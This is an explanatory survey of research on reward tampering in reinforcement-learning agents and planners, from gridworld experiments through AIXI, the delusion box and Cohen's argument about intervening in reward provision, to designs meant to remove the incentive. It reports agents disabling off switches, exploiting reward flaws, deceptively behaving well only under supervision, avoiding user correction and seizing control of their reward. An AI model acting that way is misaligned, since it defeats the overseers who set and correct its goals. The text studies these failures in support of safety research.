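In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, but not for collecting keys. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

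These experiments show that training on reward need not produce a reward-seeker, even in the part of the system that estimates reward. They can't show how often it would produce one, because the agents saw only pixels from simple games and had no obvious way to represent their reward separately from the things that came with it.

### Whisky and the off switch

Q-learning and Sarsa differ by one term in their update rules, and that difference can change how an agent treats interference with its actions. Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the agent's actual behavior, including any slips. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it learns the value of behaving as well as possible from here on, even if the agent is doing something else.

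*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the difference in grid worlds of at most 10 by 10 cells. In one, an agent walks towards gold worth 50 and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. Drinking the whisky makes 90% of the agent's later moves exploratory, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow, a more elaborate version of Q-learning, drank the whisky. With Sarsa's update instead, it learned to walk around the flask. Q-learning rates the position after a drink by the best available move, which is still to go straight for the gold, whereas Sarsa rates it by the moves the agent actually makes after drinking, which are mostly exploratory.

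In another environment, the way to the goal leads through a cell where, half the time, a supervisor halts the agent for the rest of the episode. A button on a longer route disables the interruption. A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, learned to use the button, but Rainbow did not. Here the designers want the agent to ignore the button, as Rainbow did. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change their Rainbow implementation so that, when an interruption replaced the agent's proposed move, it recorded the move that took place.

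Each agent trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and the worst quarter of the runs were dropped. The whisky result is the cleaner comparison because only the update changed, whereas A2C and Rainbow differ in many ways besides being on-policy or off-policy.

### A supervisor who overrides the agent

Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether its learned values account for interference with the agent's actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes two natural versions of Sarsa for settings where the agent can be overridden. *Empirical* Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, while *Virtual* Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the agent's policy, even if that action is overridden. Both are on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt proved that, with enough exploration, Virtual Sarsa converges to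 the same values as Q-learning, as if nobody ever interfered.

Their test has only three situations. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Doing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3. Each algorithm's final policy was the same in all 100 of its runs. The last column gives each policy's average reward.

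| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

The Q-learner keeps exploiting even after being caught repeatedly. When the supervisor forces an abort, the Q-learner applies the −3 to its estimate for aborting, so its estimate for exploiting stays high. Empirical Sarsa learns that entering reality ends badly, so it stays in the simulation, but it doesn't learn to behave better in reality.

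The evolution strategy has no value function. It tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. It found the deceptive policy, which behaves well in the simulation and then exploits the flaw in reality, but it needed far more training data to do so. An agent that always worked honestly would earn 1.8, more than either Q-learning or Empirical Sarsa earned.

Of the four algorithms, only the one that stored no estimate of reward maximised its reward. The Q-learner chose the actions that would earn the most reward if there were no supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learner's failure may be the better one, because it makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

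Ignoring interference isn't always good, though. On versions of the two gridworlds, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. No algorithm got both right, because each either takes changes to its actions into account in both gridworlds or ignores them in both.

Policy gradients fit neither group. In a further test with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst action and received an average reward of 0.55. The value learners always chose the best action and received −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the best and the middle action and did worst, at −0.54. Its derivation assumes that the action the policy chooses is the one carried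 out, which wasn't true here. Langlois and Everitt left a full account of its behaviour to later work.

### A short-sighted learner inside a longer loop

Changing what surrounds a learner can matter as much as changing its update rule. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The agent gains 1 if it cooperated on the last step, loses ½ if it cooperates now, and loses another ½ on every step regardless. Always cooperating averages 0 per step and always defecting averages −½, but defecting gives a higher reward on the current step whatever the agent did before. The paper sets the discount factor to 0, so only the current step's reward should count and the agent should defect.

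Agents trained with plain REINFORCE did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations and frequent copying, the agents often learned to cooperate. The reward function and discount factor had not changed, but the outer loop of copying now favoured learners whose earlier moves had improved their later scores.

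Q-learning could also go wrong without any outer loop, learning to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The agent can't see its previous move, so it stores one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. Since it usually repeats its previous move, cooperating tends to follow cooperation and gets credit for the reward that the earlier cooperation produced. Here too, value attaches to what the agent can represent. The result is fragile, though, because Krueger and colleagues had to plant a bad memory of defecting and fix the starting situation. Without that setup, the agent always learned to defect.

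Moving the learners between copies of the game mostly removed the cooperation, since each learner's investment then benefited another learner. The same fix failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further.

These policies had a single adjustable number, so the rates mean little for larger systems. But the mechanism matters for safety methods that rely on short-sightedness. If a team trained many of Uesato and colleagues' short-sighted approval agents and kept only the top scorers, that selection could give the agents an incentive to look for a register, even with the algorithm unchanged.

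### When the agent can change the reward itself

The update rules differ in what they assume will happen to the agent's actions, but they all treat the reward as correct. So it isn't surprising that A2C and Rainbow behaved alike in a gridworld where Leike and colleagues let them tamper with the reward. The agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and stepping into a bucket makes every plant look watered. Both agents learned to step into the bucket instead of watering the plants.

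Doing without a critic doesn't help with gaming either. Another of these worlds is a version of the boat race, in which the agent can collect points by shuttling back and forth over a single arrow on the track. A2C and Rainbow both did this. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and trained language models on some of them with GRPO, which has no critic. The models also learned to shuttle. Those with 7 and 14 billion weights earned about 22 points of reward but scored close to zero for progress around the track. Before training, the same models showed no such gap between reward and progress.

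A stored estimate can even help prevent tampering. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, ran ordinary value-based learners on four gridworlds and three simulated bodies, each with a built-in exploit. One exploit was a hidden button that gave a robot arm a reward of 50. The learners came to use the exploits. Opryshko and colleagues then added a check on each surprising experience. The program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without, and scores both by what the agent currently values. It discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores worse.

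This check serves the same purpose as the foresight Turner attributes to a clever robot, and it still works after the agent has pressed the button. Over ten seeds per task, the protected agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the agent has to value the right things before it encounters the exploit, so Opryshko and colleagues first trained it on data without tampering. For the gridworlds, where random exploration soon finds the exploits, they collected that data in versions without them. They also supplied a model of the tomato world in which the bucket had no deceptive effect.

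## Planning to maximise the reward signal: why tampering follows

The learners described so far had to press the button before its reward could change what they did. A planner can predict what pressing the button would do without trying it. The planners discussed here add up the reward signal they expect to receive from each plan and choose the plan with the largest total.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write down the simplest case, an agent that takes one action and gets one reward:

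V(a) = Σ_{s,r} B(s|a)·B(r|s)·r

B(s|a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to situation s, and B(r|s) is its probability of then observing reward r. The agent takes the action with the highest V.

Suppose our robot has an accurate model of its room, including the wire from the button to the counter. V is 1 for binning trash, 0 for idling and 10 for pressing the button, so the robot presses the button on its first move. The Q-learner needed two visits to the button, and the policy-gradient robot would probably never have learned to press it.

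The robot doesn't have to be sure about the wire to prefer pressing the button. If it thinks the button works with probability p and otherwise does nothing, a press has an expected reward of 10p, which is more than it gets from binning if p is above 10%. The threshold drops when there are more actions to come, because the robot also learns from the first press whether to keep pressing. With N actions left, trying the button once has a higher expected reward than binning every time if p > 1/(9N + 1), which is about 0.1% for N = 100.

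This design therefore builds in reward-seeking, but the formula doesn't specify whether the model includes the button. A robot whose model covers only trash and bins would keep putting trash in bins.

### AIXI

The standard theoretical planner of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody hands AIXI a model of its world. It considers every computable one at once, and at time t it chooses

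a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · Σ_{p: U(p, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^{−ℓ(p)}

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each p is a computer program that represents one hypothesis about how the world works, and U is a universal computer that runs it. Each e is a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The last sum covers every program that outputs exactly the percepts e_1 to e_m when it receives the actions a_1 to a_m. A program of ℓ(p) bits has weight 2^{−ℓ(p)}, so one that is ten bits shorter has about a thousand times the weight. AIXI learns because the sum excludes any program that fails to reproduce the percepts AIXI has already received.

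The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last step, m. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. Each sum averages over what might happen next, and each maximum then takes the value of the best action, and this repeats until step m.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. Other agents can still earn more in some worlds. AIXI is uncomputable, so researchers use it as a theoretical model to study what a very capable reward-maximiser would do.

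The bracket contains only rewards, so a reward for a clean floor counts the same as a reward for a press. According to a page on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so wouldn't do what its users were trying to train it to do.

An agent with a motive to tamper with its reward may still never do it. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, and Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, notes that it explores too little to be sure of finding the best policy and can do badly with certain starting beliefs. If it started out firmly believing that buttons electrocute robots, it might never press one and so never learn otherwise.

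### The delusion box

Most formal work on such agents assumes that the agent can't alter its own inputs. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), dropped that assumption by putting a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the world. At every step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program for the box, which the box applies to the agent's next observation. The first program passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other, including one that always outputs the maximum reward of 1.

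Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way but want different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged from its observations | Fakes the observations that mean success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself something predictable |
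| Knowledge-seeking | How much it can rule out about the world | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent's decision depends on the probability p it assigns to the box existing. Let r̄ be the average reward it would earn honestly in a world with a box. Using the box earns more than p. Not using it earns less than p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if honest work would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when p > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will start by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 by the time it is 91% sure. Higher rewards for honest work may delay the tampering, but the agent still has a reason to tamper once it is sure enough that the box exists.

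The goal-seeking agent uses the box even though it receives no reward. It is vulnerable because it judges success by observations it can forge, and a reward signal is one such observation. The knowledge-seeking agent also depends on what it observes, but it learns nothing from an observation it forged itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent is more worrying than the other two agents that use the box because it only has to falsify its reward, so it can keep observing the world and acting in it. The other two have to replace their observations, which blinds them.

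Our robot would also have a reason to avoid being unplugged, because once it is collecting 10 per step, it loses 10 for every step it spends unplugged. In a second set-up, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In one special case, the only alternative code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. The agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its own code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" here rather than theorems, and the equivalence holds strictly only in the special case. But the reasoning seems to carry over to any reward-maximiser that has secured its reward and can foresee being switched off.

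AIXI itself can't foresee that. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change the player. AIXI can predict that pressing a button will raise its reward, because its percepts include rewards, but it assumes that nothing in the world can change its policy.

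The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its actions and percepts together as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter proved that an agent with such beliefs can fail to learn even a world that echoes each action back, if an adversary picks the actions. They don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever lead to this failure, and they view a version called reflective AIXI more favourably because its hypotheses include worlds as complex as the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI does not consider worlds that contain another AIXI, so its usual guarantees don't hold in them.

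These gaps make AIXI a poor description of a physical robot, but they don't weaken the case for tampering much. An agent that knew it was part of the physical world and still tried to maximise its total reward would have the same reason to press the button, and would also have reason to guard its power supply.

### Rewriting the goal

A planner with access to its own code could also change its *utility function*, the rule that scores how things have gone. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose every action also chooses the utility function for the next step. In the paper's example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

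Whether the agent sends this command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the function it will have by then, so it maximises the expected value of

u_{t+1} + γ·u_{t+2} + γ²·u_{t+3} + …

where u_{t+1} is the function it installs now. If every function it installs returns 1 for everything, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Utilities can't exceed 1, so no policy does better, and the hedonistic agent's optimal policy is to send the command. After that it has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, it cares only about staying switched on to enjoy its utility.

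An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current function but doesn't realise that changing that function would change its later behaviour. All modifications look equally good to it, so it may wreck itself by accident. An agent that also judges by its current function but foresees this effect will leave its goal alone.

But protecting a planner's goal from being rewritten does little to prevent tampering when the goal is the reward signal. Suppose the agent's present function is "the reward I just received". The agent would press the button because that raises the reward it receives, though it wouldn't rewrite the function, because its future self would then stop collecting reward. Everitt and colleagues treat these two kinds of tampering as separate problems, and point out that their result doesn't stop the chess agent from altering the chessboard program so that it reports high reward.

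Aslanides built small, runnable approximations of AIXI and its relatives in JavaScript, and one demonstration shows an agent wireheading. The agent searches a gridworld for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile, marked in blue, modifies the agent so that all its percepts carry the maximum reward. The agent plans six steps ahead, and it searches normally until the blue tile is within six steps. It then abandons the search, goes straight to the blue tile, and does nothing useful afterwards.

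The agent set off for the blue tile before it had ever stood on it, so its model must already have predicted the payoff. The demonstration therefore illustrates the formula well, but it can't show how an agent would come to suspect that such a tile exists.

### What does the reward measure?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent has reason to suspect that the sending of the reward is what satisfies its designers, even if it has only ever been rewarded for honest work. Designers use reward to tell the agent that something about the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that it is the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

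Michael Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines that the designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as reward. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it is the number in the camera's image. Both fit everything the agent has seen, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. An agent that believed the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world, while one that believed the proximal hypothesis would try to control the camera's view.

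The argument makes six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would. Cohen imagines an agent that gets fifty plays at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to use the first few plays to find out what counts as success.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes knowing what information is worth.
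3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take lasting control of its reward.
6. An agent that is far more capable than its opponents will probably beat them if winning is possible.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent runs a test. It might hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward must follow the number on the paper, because the signal arrives through the camera, and this result rules out the distal hypothesis.

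For the robot, the distal hypothesis is that trash in the bin earns reward, and the proximal hypothesis is that whatever reaches the counter earns reward. Pressing the button would show which is right. By the earlier calculation, a robot with N actions left will try the button unless it initially considers the distal hypothesis about 9N times as likely as the proximal one. AIXI halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program, so the proximal program would have to be about 13 bits longer than the distal one to deter a robot with a thousand actions left, and about 23 bits longer to deter one with a million.

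Describing a camera, a wire and a computer from scratch takes far more than 23 bits. This fits Cohen's claim that a chess program would never test the idea that it is on Earth, inside a computer that evaluates chess games, because the idea that it gets reward for winning at chess is so much simpler. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway. Once those are in its model, the proximal hypothesis takes few extra bits to describe, and the bias that kept the chess program from testing such a hypothesis is mostly gone.

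One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis can be adjusted to fit this. If the designers press a button to mark a reward as invalid, the hypothesis becomes "what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". The adjusted hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether enough such complications could add up to a useful bias.

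The last two assumptions explain why the agent wouldn't stop at a piece of paper. If people notice the paper, they will switch the agent off, and it will lose all its later reward. Cohen argues that a planner with a long horizon would therefore secure itself against interference first, and would still want more resources to cut its risk of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million. Other AI systems might not stop it. If they too would seize their own reward given the chance, a stronger agent could offer them all maximum reward, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse.

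Cohen and Hutter conclude in a summary in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likewise write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, which is one of their reasons for extending AIXI to goals other than reward. Whether tampering leads to catastrophe depends on how much power the agent can get. The argument that an agent given honest rewards would start tampering needs only the first four assumptions, which are partly about how the agent learns.

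### Which assumptions a trained network may fail

A trained network may never model where its reward comes from. Cohen grants that a policy can do a narrow task well without reasoning about what it should be accomplishing. The CoinRun agent that always ran right is an example.

A network may also be unable to see the result of the test. A policy that never receives its reward as input could not find out which hypothesis was right by covering the camera. Many systems also stop getting rewards after training.

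Cohen answers that a capable general agent often has to discover its task as it goes, so it must observe something that it treats as evidence about its goal, such as the score on a screen or a user's praise. It can then interfere with that observation. This seems right for systems that work out their task while doing it, but they may tamper with something other than the reward from training. Cohen accepts this for a chatbot that is convinced its goal is to hear "perfect, that's great", and says it should be understood simply as a maximiser of such remarks.

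The assumption of rational exploration is also doubtful for a trained network, which has learned to experiment only to the extent that experimenting increased its reward during training. Experiments are also a significant sacrifice for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, since a test uses up a large share of them. Cohen regards short horizons as one of the more promising safeguards, but warns that an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour may find a way to break the clock that ends the hour.

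### Is AIXI the limit of anything we train?

Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, and would kill its makers first. But he argues that this has no practical relevance to alignment, because AIXI maximises reward explicitly and, as far as he knows, is not the limiting form of any real system trained by reinforcement learning. He doesn't expect reward-seeking even from a system that searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. He suspects that whether a system seeks reward depends on how much of its computation goes into search while it is running.

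When interviewers asked about Turner's essay, Cohen replied that a system that gets far more reward than any person could is unlikely to do so without trying. Cohen also doubts the comparison with evolution, which produced animals that don't care about their gene counts. Evolution responds only to what has actually happened, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world can generate situations where old habits no longer earn reward, and train the policy on them.

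That is a good reason to expect fewer leftover habits from training that uses a world model, provided the program simulates the right situations. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always next to the wall, and ordinary policy-gradient training has no world model to simulate a level where it wasn't.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, show that an agent can approach maximum reward without planning. All earlier agents with optimality proofs as general as AIXI's relied on a model of the world. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each available action, without simulating anything, and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random moves. They proved that its expected return eventually stays within a chosen margin of the best possible, as long as its hypotheses include the truth about its own future returns. If that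 margin is small enough, AIQI would eventually press the button in the robot's room.

This weakens the idea that only planners approach AIXI's behaviour. It doesn't affect Turner's main claim, because that claim is about policy gradients and AIQI still ranks its actions by predicted reward, much as a Q-learner does.

### A planner that declines the test

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that deliberately violates the assumption of rational exploration. It ranks its world models by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief. It then judges every policy by the worst model in that set, M_β:

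π = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V_ν(π)

Suppose the robot assigns 60% probability to a model in which the button pays 10, 30% to one in which it does nothing, and 8% to one in which it cuts the robot's power, with the other 2% spread over other models. An ordinary planner expects a reward of about 6 from a press, so it presses. With β = 0.5, the pessimistic robot consults only the first model and presses too. With β = 0.95, it consults all three. In two of them a press earns nothing, so it bins trash instead. It would leave the camera uncovered for the same reason. It still wants reward as much as AIXI does, but it avoids untried ways of getting it.

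On its own, such an agent would hardly try anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, who could be a person. When the mentor looks likely to do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst-case estimate, the agent lets the mentor choose the action and learns from the result. They prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

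Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event in a suitable class, and any probability below 1, there is a β that gives at least that probability that the agent will never be the first to cause the event. The designers don't need to know how to describe the event.

The theorem doesn't cover events that have a precedent. If the mentor ever presses the button, the agent can learn that doing so brings reward. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable in general. Cohen points to RAMBO, by Marc Rigter and colleagues, as a similar but practical algorithm. It trains a policy to maximise reward while training a neural world model to minimise it, subject to the model still fitting past data. Cohen thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman, but would prefer that developers avoid building reward-maximisers and train systems to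 imitate people instead.

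## Planning by the current reward function: how the incentive to tamper is removed

The pessimistic planner leaves the button alone only while it is unsure what a press would do. Another design removes the motive to press it, even if the planner knows exactly what the button does. This planner picks the plan that its explicit reward function scores highest, and it gains nothing by raising the reward signal.

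What matters is which version of the function scores the plan. Let S_t be the situation at step t, and let Θ_t be the reward function in force at that step, including any changes that the agent or its users have made by then. Everitt and colleagues compare two objectives for an agent that plans at step k and runs until step m:

Standard planner: Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ_t)

Current-function planner: Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ_k)

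In the first sum, the reward function in force at each future step scores that step, so the agent can raise the total by changing the function. In the second, today's function scores every future step, so changing it later does not affect the total.

Suppose our robot's reward program has one rule, 1 point for each piece of trash put in the bin, but each press of the button makes the counter issue 10 points regardless of the rule. With three actions left, the standard planner predicts 30 points from pressing and 3 from binning, so it presses. The current-function planner also predicts that pressing would yield 30 points, but it scores each plan by applying the existing rule to the predicted state of the room. Pressing moves no trash and therefore scores 0, so this planner bins the trash. It would do the same with the counter switched off, so it is not a reward-seeker under the strict test.

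This works only because the rule gives no points for pressing the button. If the builders had made pressing it worth 10 points, both planners would press the button.

Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing the Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. He had the agent judge imagined futures by its current reward function. To do this, the agent must be able to run the reward function on situations it has only imagined, not just receive a stream of rewards. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this query access in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. It is easy to arrange when the reward function is a short program, but much harder when it is a person's judgement.

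### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues check such designs with *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a quantity it maximises.

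For the standard planner, two kinds of path lead from the first action to the next reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The first path represents changing the world, for example by moving trash, and the second represents changing the reward function. In the diagram for an agent that plans with its current reward function, the arrow into R₂ comes from Θ₁ instead of Θ₂. The agent would get a higher score if Θ₁ assigned higher rewards, but Θ₁ was set before the agent acted, so no path leads from the action to Θ₁.

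Another rule is that if something affects reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens to get clearer images.

The agent has no incentive if the path is missing from the diagram, but it may also have none when the path is there. If the reward function already gave everything the maximum reward, the path through Θ₂ would remain, but the agent would have no reason to use it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) adds that the diagrams assume the agent acts like a maximiser and knows the set-up it faces, so they don't show problems caused by limited reasoning. The diagrams are therefore good evidence about a design, but weaker evidence about a network trained to fit it.

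### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small gridworld where an agent pushes objects into a goal area. At each step it receives

R = θ_diamond·(diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock·(rocks in the goal area)

The two θs define the reward function, and the agent can change them. Each θ has a special tile that flips it between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. Stepping on the user's tile sets the θ for diamonds to +1 and the θ for rocks to −1, which is what the user wants. At the start, the function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The map has one diamond and two rocks, and the user is directly below the agent's starting cell.

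| Design | What scores its plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard planner | The function in force at each future step | Sets both θs to +1 and gathers everything |
| Current function, expecting its goal to change | Today's function | Avoids the user and the special tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring that its goal may change | Today's function | Leaves the special tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
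| Direct learner | The user's true wishes, as far as it can infer them | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | The function that harmless behaviour would have led to | Gathers diamonds |

The standard planner gets a reward of 3 per step once all three objects are in the goal area. Without tampering, it would get 2 per step under the original settings and 1 under the correct ones.

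The second and third designs use the same sum but behave differently. A current-function planner plans with its current reward function at each step, so its goal changes whenever the function does. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, who changes the function, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. This is called *time-inconsistency*, and a planner can either take this into account or ignore it.

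A planner that takes the correction into account foresees that after meeting the user it will fetch the diamond and clear away the rocks. That outcome is bad according to its current reward function, so it walks around the user. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will generally protect their goals for this reason. The planner isn't trying to inflate its reward, but avoiding a correction still interferes with the reward process and is also a form of tampering. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human oversight and concludes that if human enforcement stands between an agent and its goal, the agent has an incentive to change the enforcement.

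The other planner chooses each action as if it would always follow its current reward function, so it expects no loss from meeting the user. It takes the direct route to the rocks, which crosses the user's tile. The function then changes, and the agent makes a new plan to gather diamonds. Everitt and colleagues take the idea from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that don't resist interruption.

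The good result depends partly on the map, though, because this agent has no reason to avoid the user or to look for them. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would presumably go on gathering rocks.

These results rest on three assumptions:

1. The reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might rewrite it to look like a more cooperative partner.
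2. The function is *uninformative* about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.
3. The function is *state-based*. It scores the state of the world and takes no account of what the reward function will be by then. "The reward I just received" breaks this assumption, which is why a planner with that function still presses the button.

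If all three assumptions hold, the only motive that the planner that expects its goal to change can have concerning the reward function is to preserve it. The planner that ignores such changes has no motive to influence the function as long as the first and third assumptions hold. Everitt and colleagues concede that the assumptions won't hold completely in many settings.

Which planner is better depends on whether accidents or designers' mistakes are the greater danger. The first protects its reward function from damage, including damage by its own clumsiness, but also from changes by its users. The second accepts any change, so if it stumbled onto a special tile that changed its reward function, it would adopt the new goal. The second is also simpler to compute because it never needs to predict its reward function, whereas the first has to work backwards from the last step, predicting what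 each later version of itself would do under each possible function. The gridworld tests of Sarsa and Q-learning suggest that some learning rules may produce agents that behave like one planner or the other without anyone intending it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes another way to give an agent goals that allow updates. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect, so the reward can't depend on whether the action blocked an update.

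### Learning the goal without steering the evidence

A planner that ignores changes to its reward function can't prepare for them either. It would be better for the agent to plan on learning more about its goal, but that gives it a reason to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that the agent must start with some values, because otherwise it would have no motivation to do anything, including learning. Most values would give it a reason to prevent their revision, and an agent that learns while it operates has many opportunities to do so.

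*Uninfluenceable* learning is meant to remove those opportunities. The *direct learner* maximises the user's true reward function, which it can't observe or change. It treats what the user says and does as evidence about that function. If assumptions like the three above hold for this evidence, then by the rule for things that matter only through later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In the gridworld, the agent goes straight to the user, as long as it knows that the user's update is trustworthy. It would not update on a source it knew to be unreliable.

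An agent that wants better evidence might forcefully interrogate its user to get it. A more basic difficulty is that the agent never sees the true reward function, so it can't learn from experience how the user's words and actions relate to it. The designers have to specify that relation in advance. They might assume that users act more or less rationally towards their goals, but this assumption doesn't hold for evidence that the agent has corrupted. If the designers get the relation wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

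The *counterfactual learner* avoids this difficulty. It predicts what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and it maximises that function. The agent can learn from data how the user updates the reward function, because the user's behaviour has the same causes in the imagined case as in the real one. It can then predict that the function would have come to reward diamonds. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case. Suppose a user sees the robot about to knock over a vase and adds a rule about vases. In the imagined case the robot was standing beside the user, so the user would have had no reason to add the rule.

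Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns its goal in one of these ways but ignores the possibility that somebody will change the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the users can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

### When the reward is the evidence

Daniel Dewey proposed an earlier kind of value learner in 2011. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and judges each possible future by the functions it would consider likely if that future happened. This leaves a loophole, because the agent may be able to choose what it will later believe.

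Everitt and Hutter work through a case in which the evidence is the reward signal. They extend their one-step planner with C(u|s,r), the probability the agent would assign to utility function u after seeing reward r in situation s:

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s|a)·B(r|s)·C(u|s,r)·u(s)

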